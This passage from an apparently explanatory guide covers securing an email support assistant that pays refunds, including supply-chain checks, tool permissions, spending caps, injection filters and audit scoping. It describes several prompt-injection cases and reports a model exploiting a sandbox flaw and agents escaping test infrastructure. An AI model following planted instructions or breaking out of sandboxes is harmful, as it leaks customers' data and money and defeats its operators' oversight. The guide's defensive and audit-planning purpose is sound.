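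- It gives a yes or no, with no measure of damage. A refund tool with a $100 limit and one with no limit get the same result.
- It concerns only the worst results of prompt injection. Meta acknowledges that an agent can still make mistakes, invent facts or hold more permissions than it needs, and calls the rule a supplement to *least privilege*, the principle of giving each component only the permissions its task requires.
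- It relies on people to supervise well. Meta warns that a user may confirm an action blindly, and Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, regards shifting the burden to users as a known failure.

### Parts that come from other people

A malicious library can steal the assistant's keys even if no text from an attacker reaches the model. The team therefore has to examine the *supply chain*, meaning everything in the product that someone else made. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) includes training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services in the supply chain, and warns that a weakness in any of these could expose training data, degrade the system or allow malicious code to run.

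In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) measured how far such chains extend. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, datasets and applications. They traced the libraries each application listed, then the libraries those needed, until they reached ones that needed no others. They found 8,862 libraries, and the chains were most often seven libraries deep. A developer who installs one library may therefore depend on several others they have never heard of.

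The researchers then compared the library versions with public vulnerability databases and found 1,229 known vulnerabilities. Of the applications, 49% depended on at least one vulnerable library, and 70% of those applications could have reduced their risk by updating to a fixed version.

These figures don't mean that attackers could break into half of the applications, because a flaw may be in a part of a library that the application never uses. Nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, so many were probably demonstrations that nobody maintained. A shop that takes payments should have fewer flaws in its application. But publishers had already released fixes for 1,152 of the 1,229 flaws.

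Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further. Ma and colleagues traced 109,211 models and found that 90% descended from just 161, so a fault in one popular model could reach thousands of others. Datasets were much harder to trace, because only 308 applications named one directly. The team used an LLM to extract the rest from model descriptions and checked its answers by hand. The results are therefore little help in estimating how much poisoned data is in use.

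A team that downloads a model should also check the file, because some formats can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents digital signatures as a way to verify that a model is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it. A signature can't show that the publisher trained the model on clean data, however. The support assistant's LLM runs on its supplier's computers, so the shop has no file to check and must rely on the supplier's answers. OWASP suggests citing specific AISVS requirements when evaluating vendors, which makes vague answers easier to spot.

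The shop should repeat the three-condition check before it adds or updates a connector or a skill, because either can give an agent a property it lacked. A connector links an agent to an outside service, often through MCP. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular task. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that had all three of his conditions by itself. It could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. A skill's instructions go into the agent's context, so its publisher can influence the agent with an update.

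### What a component list adds

The inventory so far is written for people, but a *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists a product's components in a format that programs can read. Suppose researchers announce a flaw in version 4.1 of a library that opens email attachments. A scanner can use the SBOM to check within minutes whether the shop's assistant contains that version, even if it is seven libraries deep. Otherwise, a developer has to search for it herself, and she may not hear of the flaw.

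In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements to add to an ordinary SBOM when it describes an AI system. The elements are grouped into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. A model's entry includes its version, producer and *hash*, a short code computed from the model's file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Another element describes how data flows between components and outside services, so the shop can attach the map it has already drawn.

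The elements are voluntary, and the group states that a list is not enough by itself, so the shop also has to connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities. Allan Friedman, who led work on SBOMs at the US cyber security agency CISA until July 2025, liked many of the clusters but found many "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Two companies would report the same version number for a library but could describe the robustness of the same model quite differently.

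An ordinary SBOM also doesn't record changes to the system prompt, according to Kovrr's *AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), because editing the prompt changes how an application behaves but replaces no software component. The G7 elements don't include system prompts either. The shop should add its own entry for the prompt, with a version number and a hash, so that an investigator can tell which instructions the assistant had on a given day.

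### Requirements for the support assistant

The team can now write requirements. A useful requirement describes something that a named person can build, preferably in conventional software, and that an auditor can check. "The assistant must resist prompt injection" would be a poor one, because nobody could show that the shop had met it.

The shop wrote the requirements below for its own system, except the rule on replacing keys, which applies an AISVS requirement directly. For the others, the team should look in the AISVS chapters for more detailed requirements on the same subjects.

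| Requirement | Source | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lookup returns only the orders of the customer who is writing, after the mail system has verified the sender's address. | AISVS chapter 5 (access control); GDPR Article 32 | Order system lead | A test email asks about someone else's order, and the lookup returns nothing. |
| The refund service refuses more than $100 in total per order and pays only to the original payment method. | AISVS chapter 9 (agents); excessive agency in OWASP's ten risks | Payments lead | The service rejects a test refund of $101, and the second of two $60 refunds on one order. |
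| A person, or a fixed rule outside the model, confirms every refund. | Meta's Rule of Two | Customer service manager | A log names the person or rule behind each of last month's refunds. |
| Replies go only to the verified sender and contain no images or links from outside the shop's website. | Willison's external communication condition; AISVS chapter 7 (output control) | Email tool developer | The email tool blocks a test reply that contains an outside image. |
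| The help store contains only published articles, and only editors can add to it. | AISVS chapter 8 (retrieval stores) | Chief editor | A list shows who can add articles, and an attempt from another account fails. |
| The shop replaces each of the assistant's keys every 30 days. | AISVS v1.0-C9.4.3 | Infrastructure lead | The key store shows when each key was created. |
| Every release has a new component list that includes models, libraries and prompts. | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group; AISVS chapter 6 (supply chain) | Infrastructure lead | The list matches the versions on the live system. |
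| Spending on the model stops at a daily limit. | Unbounded consumption in OWASP's ten risks | Infrastructure lead | A simulated flood of emails stops at the limit and alerts a member of staff. |
| The shop records every tool call with the email that led to it. | AISVS chapter 12 (monitoring); GDPR Article 33 | Security lead | An auditor picks a refund at random and traces it to an email. |

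## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Like David C, the leaders of OWASP's 2026 risk list assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, according to ReversingLabs. They advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate and instead improve the system around it so that nothing critical breaks when an attack succeeds.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, compares the model to an ordinary computer program. An operating system checks each request a program makes instead of trusting the program to leave other people's files alone. The researchers recommend that conventional software, called a *reference monitor*, similarly check each of an agent's actions before it happens and allow or refuse it under a written policy. Even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, the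 shop loses no money on a bad refund that the monitor refuses.

Controls vary in how much they rely on the model. A refund limit in the payment software holds even if an attacker dictates every word of the model's output, whereas a warning in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. A team should build limits in conventional software first and treat anything that depends on the model's behaviour as extra protection.

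### Permissions in the tools

A careless developer might give the assistant a database account that can read every order, and rely on the system prompt to tell it to read only the current customer's orders. A single successful injection would then let an attacker read every customer's orders.

The tool is safer if it uses the customer's own rights. The mail system verifies the sender's address, and the shop's code attaches the matching customer number to every lookup. The model supplies only an order number in its tool call, so it can't change the customer number. If the order belongs to someone else, the database returns nothing.

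This restriction also denies help to some people with legitimate requests, such as a customer who ordered with her work address but writes from her private one, or someone who received the kettle as a present. Staff must answer these people, or the shop must find another way to verify them.

The check fails if any route to the data bypasses it. If the developers later add a tool that finds orders by postcode and forget to attach the customer number, an attacker can use that tool to reach other customers' orders. The check also does little if the user has broad rights. An office assistant that runs with a manager's rights can open every salary file the manager can. And the check controls which data the assistant reads, but not where the data goes. The man who hid an injection in a gift message wanted his former partner's address, which the assistant was allowed to read because she was the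 one writing to it.

Permissions are easier to set for the shop's support assistant than for a general-purpose agent. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. Similarly, the support assistant only reads one customer's orders, pays small refunds and replies, so its developers can write the rules once. A general agent gets its task in everyday language, and the task can change along the way. Turning such a task into precise rules is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

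### A separate identity for the agent

The assistant should also have its own account on the order database. If it logs in with an employee's account, it can do everything the employee can, and nobody can later work out which of them changed an order. With its own account, the assistant can have fewer permissions than any employee, and the shop can cancel its keys without locking anyone out.

A good record identifies both the assistant and the customer it was acting for. The shop can also issue a new key for each email that works for only a few minutes and only for that customer's orders, so a thief who steals one gets access to very little.

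The extra work is mostly administrative, since someone has to create the accounts, replace the keys and remove permissions that the assistant no longer uses. New guidance is still coming out. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents.

An identity proves only which program sent a request. A manipulated assistant still has valid keys, so the refund service will accept its requests as before. The shop needs the identity so that it can apply its other limits to the assistant.

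### Isolated execution

Some components need no access to the rest of the system. The shop's code has to open attachments to extract their text, and a malicious file might exploit a flaw in the library that opens them. The shop can run that library in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no keys, no network connection and no files except the attachment. The code then takes out the text and deletes the sandbox. The text may still contain an injection, but an attacker can't use the file to steal anything directly.

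Isolation restricts the support assistant little because it never runs code of its own. It would restrict a coding agent much more, since the agent has to install libraries and run programs, and data could leak through every connection that its developers allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make the agent put private data into a plausible message, and the sandbox will let the message through.

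Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had exempted ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping looks up the address it is given, and that lookup can carry data to whoever controls the address, so a planted instruction could leak a developer's secret keys.

Sandboxes also have bugs, and capable models can find them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which presents the model's safety test results, reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In a more serious incident at OpenAI, agents in internal tests escaped through shared infrastructure and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

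### A cap on refunds

The support assistant can refund up to $100 per order. That limits the damage from one malicious email, but a thousand of them could still cause a large loss. The shop therefore also caps automatic refunds at $2,000 a day, and a person handles the rest.

Suppose an attacker makes $n$ attempts in a day, a share $s$ of them succeed, and each success costs the shop $r$ dollars. With a cap of $C$, the day's loss is

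$$L = \min(C,\; n \times s \times r)$$

If attackers make 1,000 attempts at $100 each and 1% succeed, the shop loses $1,000. If 57% succeed, it loses $57,000 without the cap but only $2,000 with it, and the capped loss stays at $2,000 even if every attempt succeeds. The shop can therefore work out the most it can lose in a day without knowing the success rate $s$, which is useful because $s$ is hard to measure and changes whenever attackers devise a new attack.

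The shop bases the cap on its ordinary refunds. If 3% of its 40,000 monthly emails lead to a refund averaging $30, it pays out about $1,200 a day. A daily cap of $2,000 leaves room for days with more refunds than usual. Raising the cap to $20,000 would mean it never inconvenienced anyone, but would allow ten times the loss.

The cap holds only if the developers build it properly:

- The refund service must keep the running total, because a manipulated assistant could report a false one.
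- The service must check the total and add to it in a single step. Otherwise two refunds that arrive together might both see a total of $1,900 and both go through.
- The total should cover the previous 24 hours. If it resets at midnight, an attacker can take $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after.
- Reaching the cap must alert someone. An attacker who takes the full amount every day for a month costs the shop $60,000.

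An attacker can also hurt honest customers by using up the daily refund cap early in the day, because anyone else who is owed a refund that day then has to wait for a member of staff. For the shop, a limited loss and some annoyed customers are still better than an unlimited loss.

The $2,000 cap applies only to automatic refunds. It doesn't limit refunds that a person approves by mistake, and it doesn't protect customer data. The assistant could email a customer's address to a stranger without spending any money, and the shop couldn't get the address back. The cap also doesn't stop the assistant from insulting customers or promising them a 90-day returns period.

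The shop's requirements already limit daily spending on the model. The developers can also cap the number of tool calls per email and the length of an email the assistant will read. An attacker who uses up the daily budget shuts the assistant down until the next day. Limits per sender make this harder, although an attacker can easily create more email addresses.

### Safe handling of output

Stolen data usually leaves through an ordinary product feature. In all eleven real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines, information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. In one, a document or website planted instructions in the memory feature of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker through an invisible image, as in the gift-message attack.

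Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that OWASP's entry on improper output handling grew in 2026 to include software that fetches links automatically. The shop's requirement for replies guards against such automatic fetching, and plain code in the email tool can enforce it by deleting outside images and links. Tool calls should be restricted in the same way, with the refund service accepting an order number and an amount and rejecting anything else.

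These rules make replies plainer. A customer who wants to track her parcel needs a link to the courier's website, but the email tool would delete it. The developers can allow this link by having the shop's code build it from the tracking number, so the model never writes a web address itself.

This control tends to fail at its exceptions. Willison warns in *The Summer of Johann* about lists that allow a whole domain such as azure.net, where Microsoft's customers can host their own services. An attacker can rent a service there and receive the data at an approved address. The shop should list exact addresses and check that no page on its own website redirects visitors to an arbitrary address supplied in a link.

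Removing links can't stop the assistant from revealing private information to the wrong person in plain text. To prevent that, the shop relies on the lookup returning only the right customer's data.

### Human approval

A person can catch things that fixed rules miss, such as a photo of a cracked kettle that isn't the model the customer bought. The assistant prepares the refund, the refund service holds it, and an employee approves or rejects it.

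But people stop reading the requests they approve. The shop pays about 40 refunds a day. If one in a thousand is fraudulent, an employee who checks them all will see one every 25 days, after correctly pressing "approve" about a thousand times. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes tired or overloaded people approving unsafe actions as a safety risk in itself. An approver may also not understand what he's approving. For example, few people would see anything wrong with a request to run ping.

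The employee's screen should show the customer's email and the order record directly, together with the exact amount and recipient of the refund. If it shows a summary written by the assistant instead, an injection that fooled the assistant can also put a convincing reason for the refund in that summary.

The shop's approvers will check refund requests more carefully if they have fewer to check. A fixed rule can approve a refund if the parcel arrived in the past 30 days, the amount is no more than the customer paid, and this is the customer's first refund this year. A person then reviews only the remaining requests, which might be five a day, few enough to look into properly. The rule will sometimes approve a refund based on a convincing lie, but the shop loses no more than the customer paid.

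### Filters and warnings in the prompt

A *filter* is a separate check, often another model, meant to block harmful input or output. It might check each email before the assistant reads it and hold back any that seem to contain an injection. Warnings in the prompt take even less effort to add. The developers mark which passages are data, or repeat the real task after the customer's text.

Published tests of such defences often gave excellent results, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, suspected that the tests were too easy. Most used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. A real attacker who fails will look at what stopped him and change the attack. This is called an *adaptive attack*.

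The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. Some of the defences were against prompt injection, and others were against users who try to get harmful content out of a model. The team had four methods:

- A program uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes in wording would help the attack.
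- Another model writes attacks, and the team trains it further on whatever works.
- A search keeps the most promising attacks, has a model rewrite them, and repeats.
- People try by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

The *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal, rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two ways of wording the prompt, which had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, now let through more than 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth against 71%. The human competitors, who had only limited information about the defences, eventually succeeded in every scenario. The team compared them with the automated search on a subset of cases, where the search succeeded in 69% and the people in 100%.

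One of the cleverer defences ran the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent made the same tool call both times, the call must have come from planted text. The search beat this defence 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the search against the filters could use each filter's confidence scores. Someone who emails the shop sees only whether a reply or a refund arrives. The 90% is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen to the shop, but it shows that a near-zero result against old attacks is almost no evidence about new ones. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the rates for different defences, because the tests differed.

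Filters also stop emails from honest customers. Suppose a filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly stops 1% of ordinary emails. If the shop gets 40 injections and about 40,000 ordinary emails a month, the filter stops 36 of the injections and about 400 of the ordinary emails, so more than nine in ten of the emails it stops are harmless. A stricter filter would stop even more harmless emails, because many successful attacks look like normal business messages.

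Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which are probably most of what a shop selling kettles will face. The shop can reasonably buy a filter, but it shouldn't treat the filter as a reason to give the assistant a more powerful tool.

### How well current models resist

Model makers also train their models to rank the sources of their text, which helps the shop without any work on its part. But the trained models still can't perfectly distinguish an attack from a customer's legitimate request to follow attached instructions. The shop can't inspect the training, so it has to judge it by the results the makers publish.

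Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in five ways for its card of September 1, 2026. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, carried out or supplied the attacks for four of them.

| Test | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,804 stored attacks, in coding, tool use and operating a computer | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, automated attacker, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
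| Coding, stronger automated attacker, same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts | 0%, with a check on tool calls as well |

The rates run from almost zero to more than half for the same model, so one number can't describe its resistance. The stored attacks come from public competitions such as the one in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). They are realistic but don't change when they fail. The stronger coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios Gray Swan then used to test it. Anthropic calls this highly permissive and points out that real attackers don't usually know the system they attack, and that repeated attempts may get them noticed. Even so, with the filters on, at least one attack worked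 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

The tool-use part of the stored attacks is closest to the support assistant's work, and the attack success rate there was 0.0% within 15 attempts. That is encouraging, but the card's tests with automated attackers cover only coding and operating a computer, so they don't show what a determined attacker would achieve against an agent that reads emails and pays refunds.

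In the harder coding test, every successful attack got through because another safeguard had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's systems do this when they suspect that a request involves hacking, and they did it for about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison somewhat favors Fable 5.1, since the requests that looked most like hacking went to Opus 4.8. A customer of any model company should ask which model answers, and whether that can change from one request to the next.

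Published attack success rates also go out of date. In the September card, the rates for Claude Opus 5 are 0.4% on one attempt and 4.8% within 15 attempts, at least double the summer figures that Schneier reported. By then the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and it included the switch to an older model. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September's 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven with the safeguards off and in none with them on.

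Even so, models have become better at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a computer through its screen, 78.6% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios after 200 attempts. Filters have improved too. In an earlier browser test with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its old safeguards reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while new ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and its card also covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

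It is worth paying for a model that resists manipulation because software limits can't prevent some harms. For example, a limit in the payment software doesn't stop a manipulated assistant from sending a customer a cruel reply, but a model that is manipulated half as often will send such replies half as often. The shop should choose a resistant model and still set its permissions as if it were easy to manipulate.

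### Keeping plans away from untrusted text

With filters and training, a model still reads untrusted text while it decides what to do next. Developers can instead design the application so that the model makes its decisions before untrusted text arrives, or so that only a model that can't take actions reads that text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

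| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | Pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no. | Give a wrong answer about its own document |
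| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools. | Corrupt the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, which then runs on the untrusted data. | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's text once it has served its purpose. | Affect the steps before the deletion |

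CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines several of these designs. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to send the courier's latest message to the customer on order 5512.

1. A model with access to tools reads the employee's request, which the system trusts. It writes a short program: look up the order, fetch the courier's message, have it summarised, and email the summary to the customer.
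2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these steps one by one.
3. A second model, which has no tools, summarises the courier's message. If the message contains an injection, the summary may be nonsense, but the list of steps doesn't change.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares these labels with the action and allows or refuses it.

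The labels matter when the plan is sound but an attacker controls the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which develops the design further, explains that separating the two models doesn't prevent this attack. If the plan takes the recipient's address from the courier's message, an attacker can put his own address there. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the message, so a policy that accepts only addresses from the order database will block the email.

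With this protection, an agent completes fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that CaMeL completed 77% of the office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo, about a twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. Many businesses would accept that loss, but somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that allows too much gives no protection.

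Later work deals with weaknesses in the design. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state what must happen and in what order, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

The shop has a more basic problem with CaMeL, which relies on a trusted person to make the request. The support assistant takes its requests from customers, and any of them may be an attacker. If the planning model reads a hostile email, the plan itself can be hostile. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead recommend the action selector and context minimisation. The shop could apply them to refunds like this:

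1. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with three fields: the type of request, chosen from a list of six, the order number, and whether the customer reports damage.
2. The shop's code checks the form, looks up the order with the sender's own rights, and applies the refund rule. The lookup leaves out gift messages and delivery instructions, which a refund doesn't require.
3. The code discards the email. A model then writes the reply from the form, the result of the refund and the returns policy.

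An injection in the email can now only make the model fill in the form falsely. A dishonest customer could get the same result by falsely claiming that her kettle was cracked, so the injection gives an attacker no advantage.

The replies will be less personal. If a customer mentions that the kettle was for her mother's birthday tomorrow, the model that answers her won't receive that detail. Some emails won't fit the form, and if those are a tenth of the total, staff will have to answer 4,000 a month. The shop can reduce that number by sending general questions, such as how to descale a kettle, to a second version of the assistant that has the help articles but no access to orders or refunds.

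## Scoping and commissioning a security audit

The shop's developers have written requirements for the support assistant and built limits into its tools. So far, only the people who built the refund service have checked that it refuses refunds over $100, and they may overlook the same problems in testing that they overlooked while building it. The shop therefore wants an outsider to check. Sellers offer at least six services that a buyer might call an AI audit, and each checks something different.

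| Service | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Would the system be safe if the developers built it as drawn? | Did they build it that way? |
| Code and configuration review | Do the code, permissions and settings contain mistakes? | How does the model behave under attack? |
| Penetration test | Can a skilled tester break in within the agreed scope and time? | What lies outside the scope or takes longer to find? |
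| Red teaming | Can someone reach a chosen goal, such as another customer's address, by any route? | Which weaknesses would serve a different goal? |
| Conformity check | Does the system meet each requirement of a standard such as AISVS? | Is there a weakness that no requirement covers? |
| Certification of a management system | Does the company manage its AI in an orderly way? | Does any particular product resist attack? |

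Red teaming is only as useful as the goal and methods the team chooses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to testing the security of a bank. A team that tries to pick the locks learns about the doors, but little about whether a stranger could talk his way past the staff. If the bank is mainly worried about the staff, a good result on the doors gives it false confidence.

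The support assistant needs both a penetration test and a review of its code and configuration. During this work, the auditors can also collect evidence for the shop's written requirements, which covers much of a conformity check at little extra cost.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves open

A supplier might offer the shop an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of a test report. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds one. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes it as independent confirmation that the company is taking "proactive steps" to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. That claim is about how AWS works, and would be true whether or not an attacker could break into a given product.

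ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers, to make these audits more consistent and credible. It includes rules on certifiers' competence, conflicts of interest and audit time, so a buyer has some reason to trust the certificate for what it covers. Certifiers assess products separately. For example, BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, certifies management systems and also sells a technical assessment of individual products.

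Suppose a certifier visits the shop. He asks who is responsible for the assistant, reads a risk assessment that rates refund fraud as serious, and sees minutes in which managers agreed on a daily cap of $2,000. The documents are accurate, and the shop deserves its certificate. But the refund service checks the day's total and updates it in separate steps, so simultaneous refunds can still cost the shop more than $2,000 in a day.

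### How much to show the auditors

Testers can work from outside with only what an attacker would have (black-box testing), or the client can give them its code, prompts, tool definitions and logs (white-box testing). According to NCC Group, a security consultancy, everyone agreed in theory that a test should assume a knowledgeable attacker, but most penetration testers worked from outside, probably because it seemed closer to a real attack.

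*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors of AI systems should have at least enough access to test them from outside, because these tests provide evidence about how the actual system behaves. A diagram may show a check that somebody switched off last month. Outside tests also don't depend on how the model works, so the shop can repeat them when it changes models.

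An outside tester can reach the refund service only through the model. Suppose refunds are limited to $100, and 1% of her injected emails make the model request $101. She has to send about 100 emails, on average, for each request that reaches the service. A tester with inside access can send the request to the service directly and see at once whether the service refuses it. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends this kind of direct test because a limit that exists only in the system prompt will not stop an injection.

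Some mistakes are also nearly invisible from outside. The German testing firm cirosec, in *Penetration Testing LLM Web Apps* (2026), reports that developers often give tools general-purpose credentials with far too much access, because passing on each user's own rights is complicated. An outside tester may never send a request that exposes this, but a reviewer can see it in the configuration. The firm's testers also read the code that turns a model's output into a formatted web page, to learn what it can display. The usual alternative is to try attacks in batches and see which ones work.

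*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for audits of models, where the fullest access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The shop doesn't have its supplier's weights, so it can't share them, but it can share most of the other material the paper lists, such as code, documentation, deployment details and the results of its own tests.

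The main argument against giving auditors full access is that they then hold material an attacker would want, and may report attacks that no outsider could discover. The company can deal with the first problem by withholding live keys and customer data, and with the second by asking the auditors to state what knowledge each attack required. Full access is the fairer test because an attacker has months to learn what the auditors must learn in two weeks. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, since finding no problems is much weaker evidence when the auditors saw only the system's replies.

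### What the agreement must settle

- Which systems the auditors may attack. OWASP divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure (including keys and logs), and messages between agents. The support assistant works alone, so the shop can drop the last. OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings, which stops a reader from mistaking an untested part for a safe one.
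- Where the attacker starts. A stranger with an email address, a customer with past orders and a thief with a stolen key can do very different things.
- Which accounts and data the auditors use. They need at least two invented customers to find out whether one can see the other's orders. Real data would spread further than the shop might expect. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 stays in storage for up to 30 days for abuse detection, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.
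- Which version they test. OWASP advises using the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. If the supplier sometimes passes requests to an older model, the test system must do the same.
- How much they may spend. Every test email costs the shop money for the model, and a test of the spending limit could use up a month's budget in an afternoon.
- When they must stop. Microsoft requires anyone who tests its online services to stop immediately on reaching data they have no right to, report it and delete it. It also forbids using a flaw any further than is necessary to prove that it exists.
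- What happens afterwards. The agreement should include a retest, because a fix may not work, and say who may publish what. A flaw in a supplier's product should go to the supplier first. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* asks researchers to report security problems in its programming interface immediately through its disclosure programme.

### Permission from suppliers

Each email containing a prompt injection that the auditors send to the assistant also reaches the model provider, whose monitoring may flag the auditors as attackers. If the provider suspends the account, the live assistant could stop working too.

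The model companies' rules don't make clear how much security testing a buyer may commission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids bypassing the restrictions in its products, by prompt injection for example, without prior authorisation. It allows people to test the security of systems they own, but only as an exception to a different clause, about breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards, with case-by-case exceptions. Yet OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs developers to an open-source tool for attacking their own applications, so the company evidently expects some testing. The shop should describe its plan to the model company and get written permission.

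Other suppliers differ in how much testing they allow. Microsoft encourages customers to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt, provided they stay within their own part of its cloud. OpenRouter, through which developers reach many companies' models, requires approval for red teaming, which generally takes five business days according to its *Red Teaming*. Amazon doesn't support any penetration tests by customers of Connect Customer, its contact-centre service, and requires approval for load tests at least two weeks ahead, according to AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*. A shop that built its assistant on such a service would have to rely on Amazon's own tests for that part, so it is better to learn about these limits before signing up.

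### A scope for the support assistant

The shop could send this to the firms it invites to bid:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether someone who can email the shop, or put text into an order, can obtain money or another customer's data. |
| In scope | The code that builds the context, system prompt, help store, attachment reader, order lookup, refund service, email tool, staff approval screen, keys and logs |
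| Out of scope | The internal systems of the model company, payment provider and email service; the rest of the shop's website |
| Attacker's starting access | First a stranger, a customer and a person sending a gift; then a thief who holds one of the assistant's keys |
| Auditors' access | Code, prompts, tool definitions, configuration and logs from the first day |
| Test system | A copy of the live one, with the same model version and filters, 20 invented customers and the payment provider's test mode |
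| Goals | More than $100 on one order; more than $2,000 in automatic refunds within 24 hours; a refund for goods nobody bought; another customer's address |
| Limits | 10,000 emails and $1,500 of model use; no flooding of suppliers' systems |
| Stop and phone the security lead | If real customer data appears, real money moves or a test reaches a supplier's internal systems |
| Permission | Written consent from all three suppliers before work starts |
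| Results | A report that lists access, versions, attack success rates and anything untested; one retest within 60 days; the shop may show the report to customers and publish a summary after the fixes |

A hurried manager might write "test the chatbot for prompt injection" instead. The developers would then give the auditor a test mailbox and disconnect the refund tool, because it isn't part of the chatbot and they don't want to pay out money by accident. She eventually gets the chatbot to say that the shop has refunded $500, but she can't tell whether the refund service would have paid. If it would have refused, her report may make a harmless false statement look like a disaster. She also can't find the mistake that lets two simultaneous refunds exceed the daily cap, because none of her requests reaches the service.

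An audit could realistically miss a costly flaw this way. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the consultancy Kroll, describes a retailer's refund application that accepted pictures of invoices and had no chat window. By adding text to a picture, Kroll's testers got the application to immediately approve a refund that should have gone to a person for review.

### Choosing the auditors

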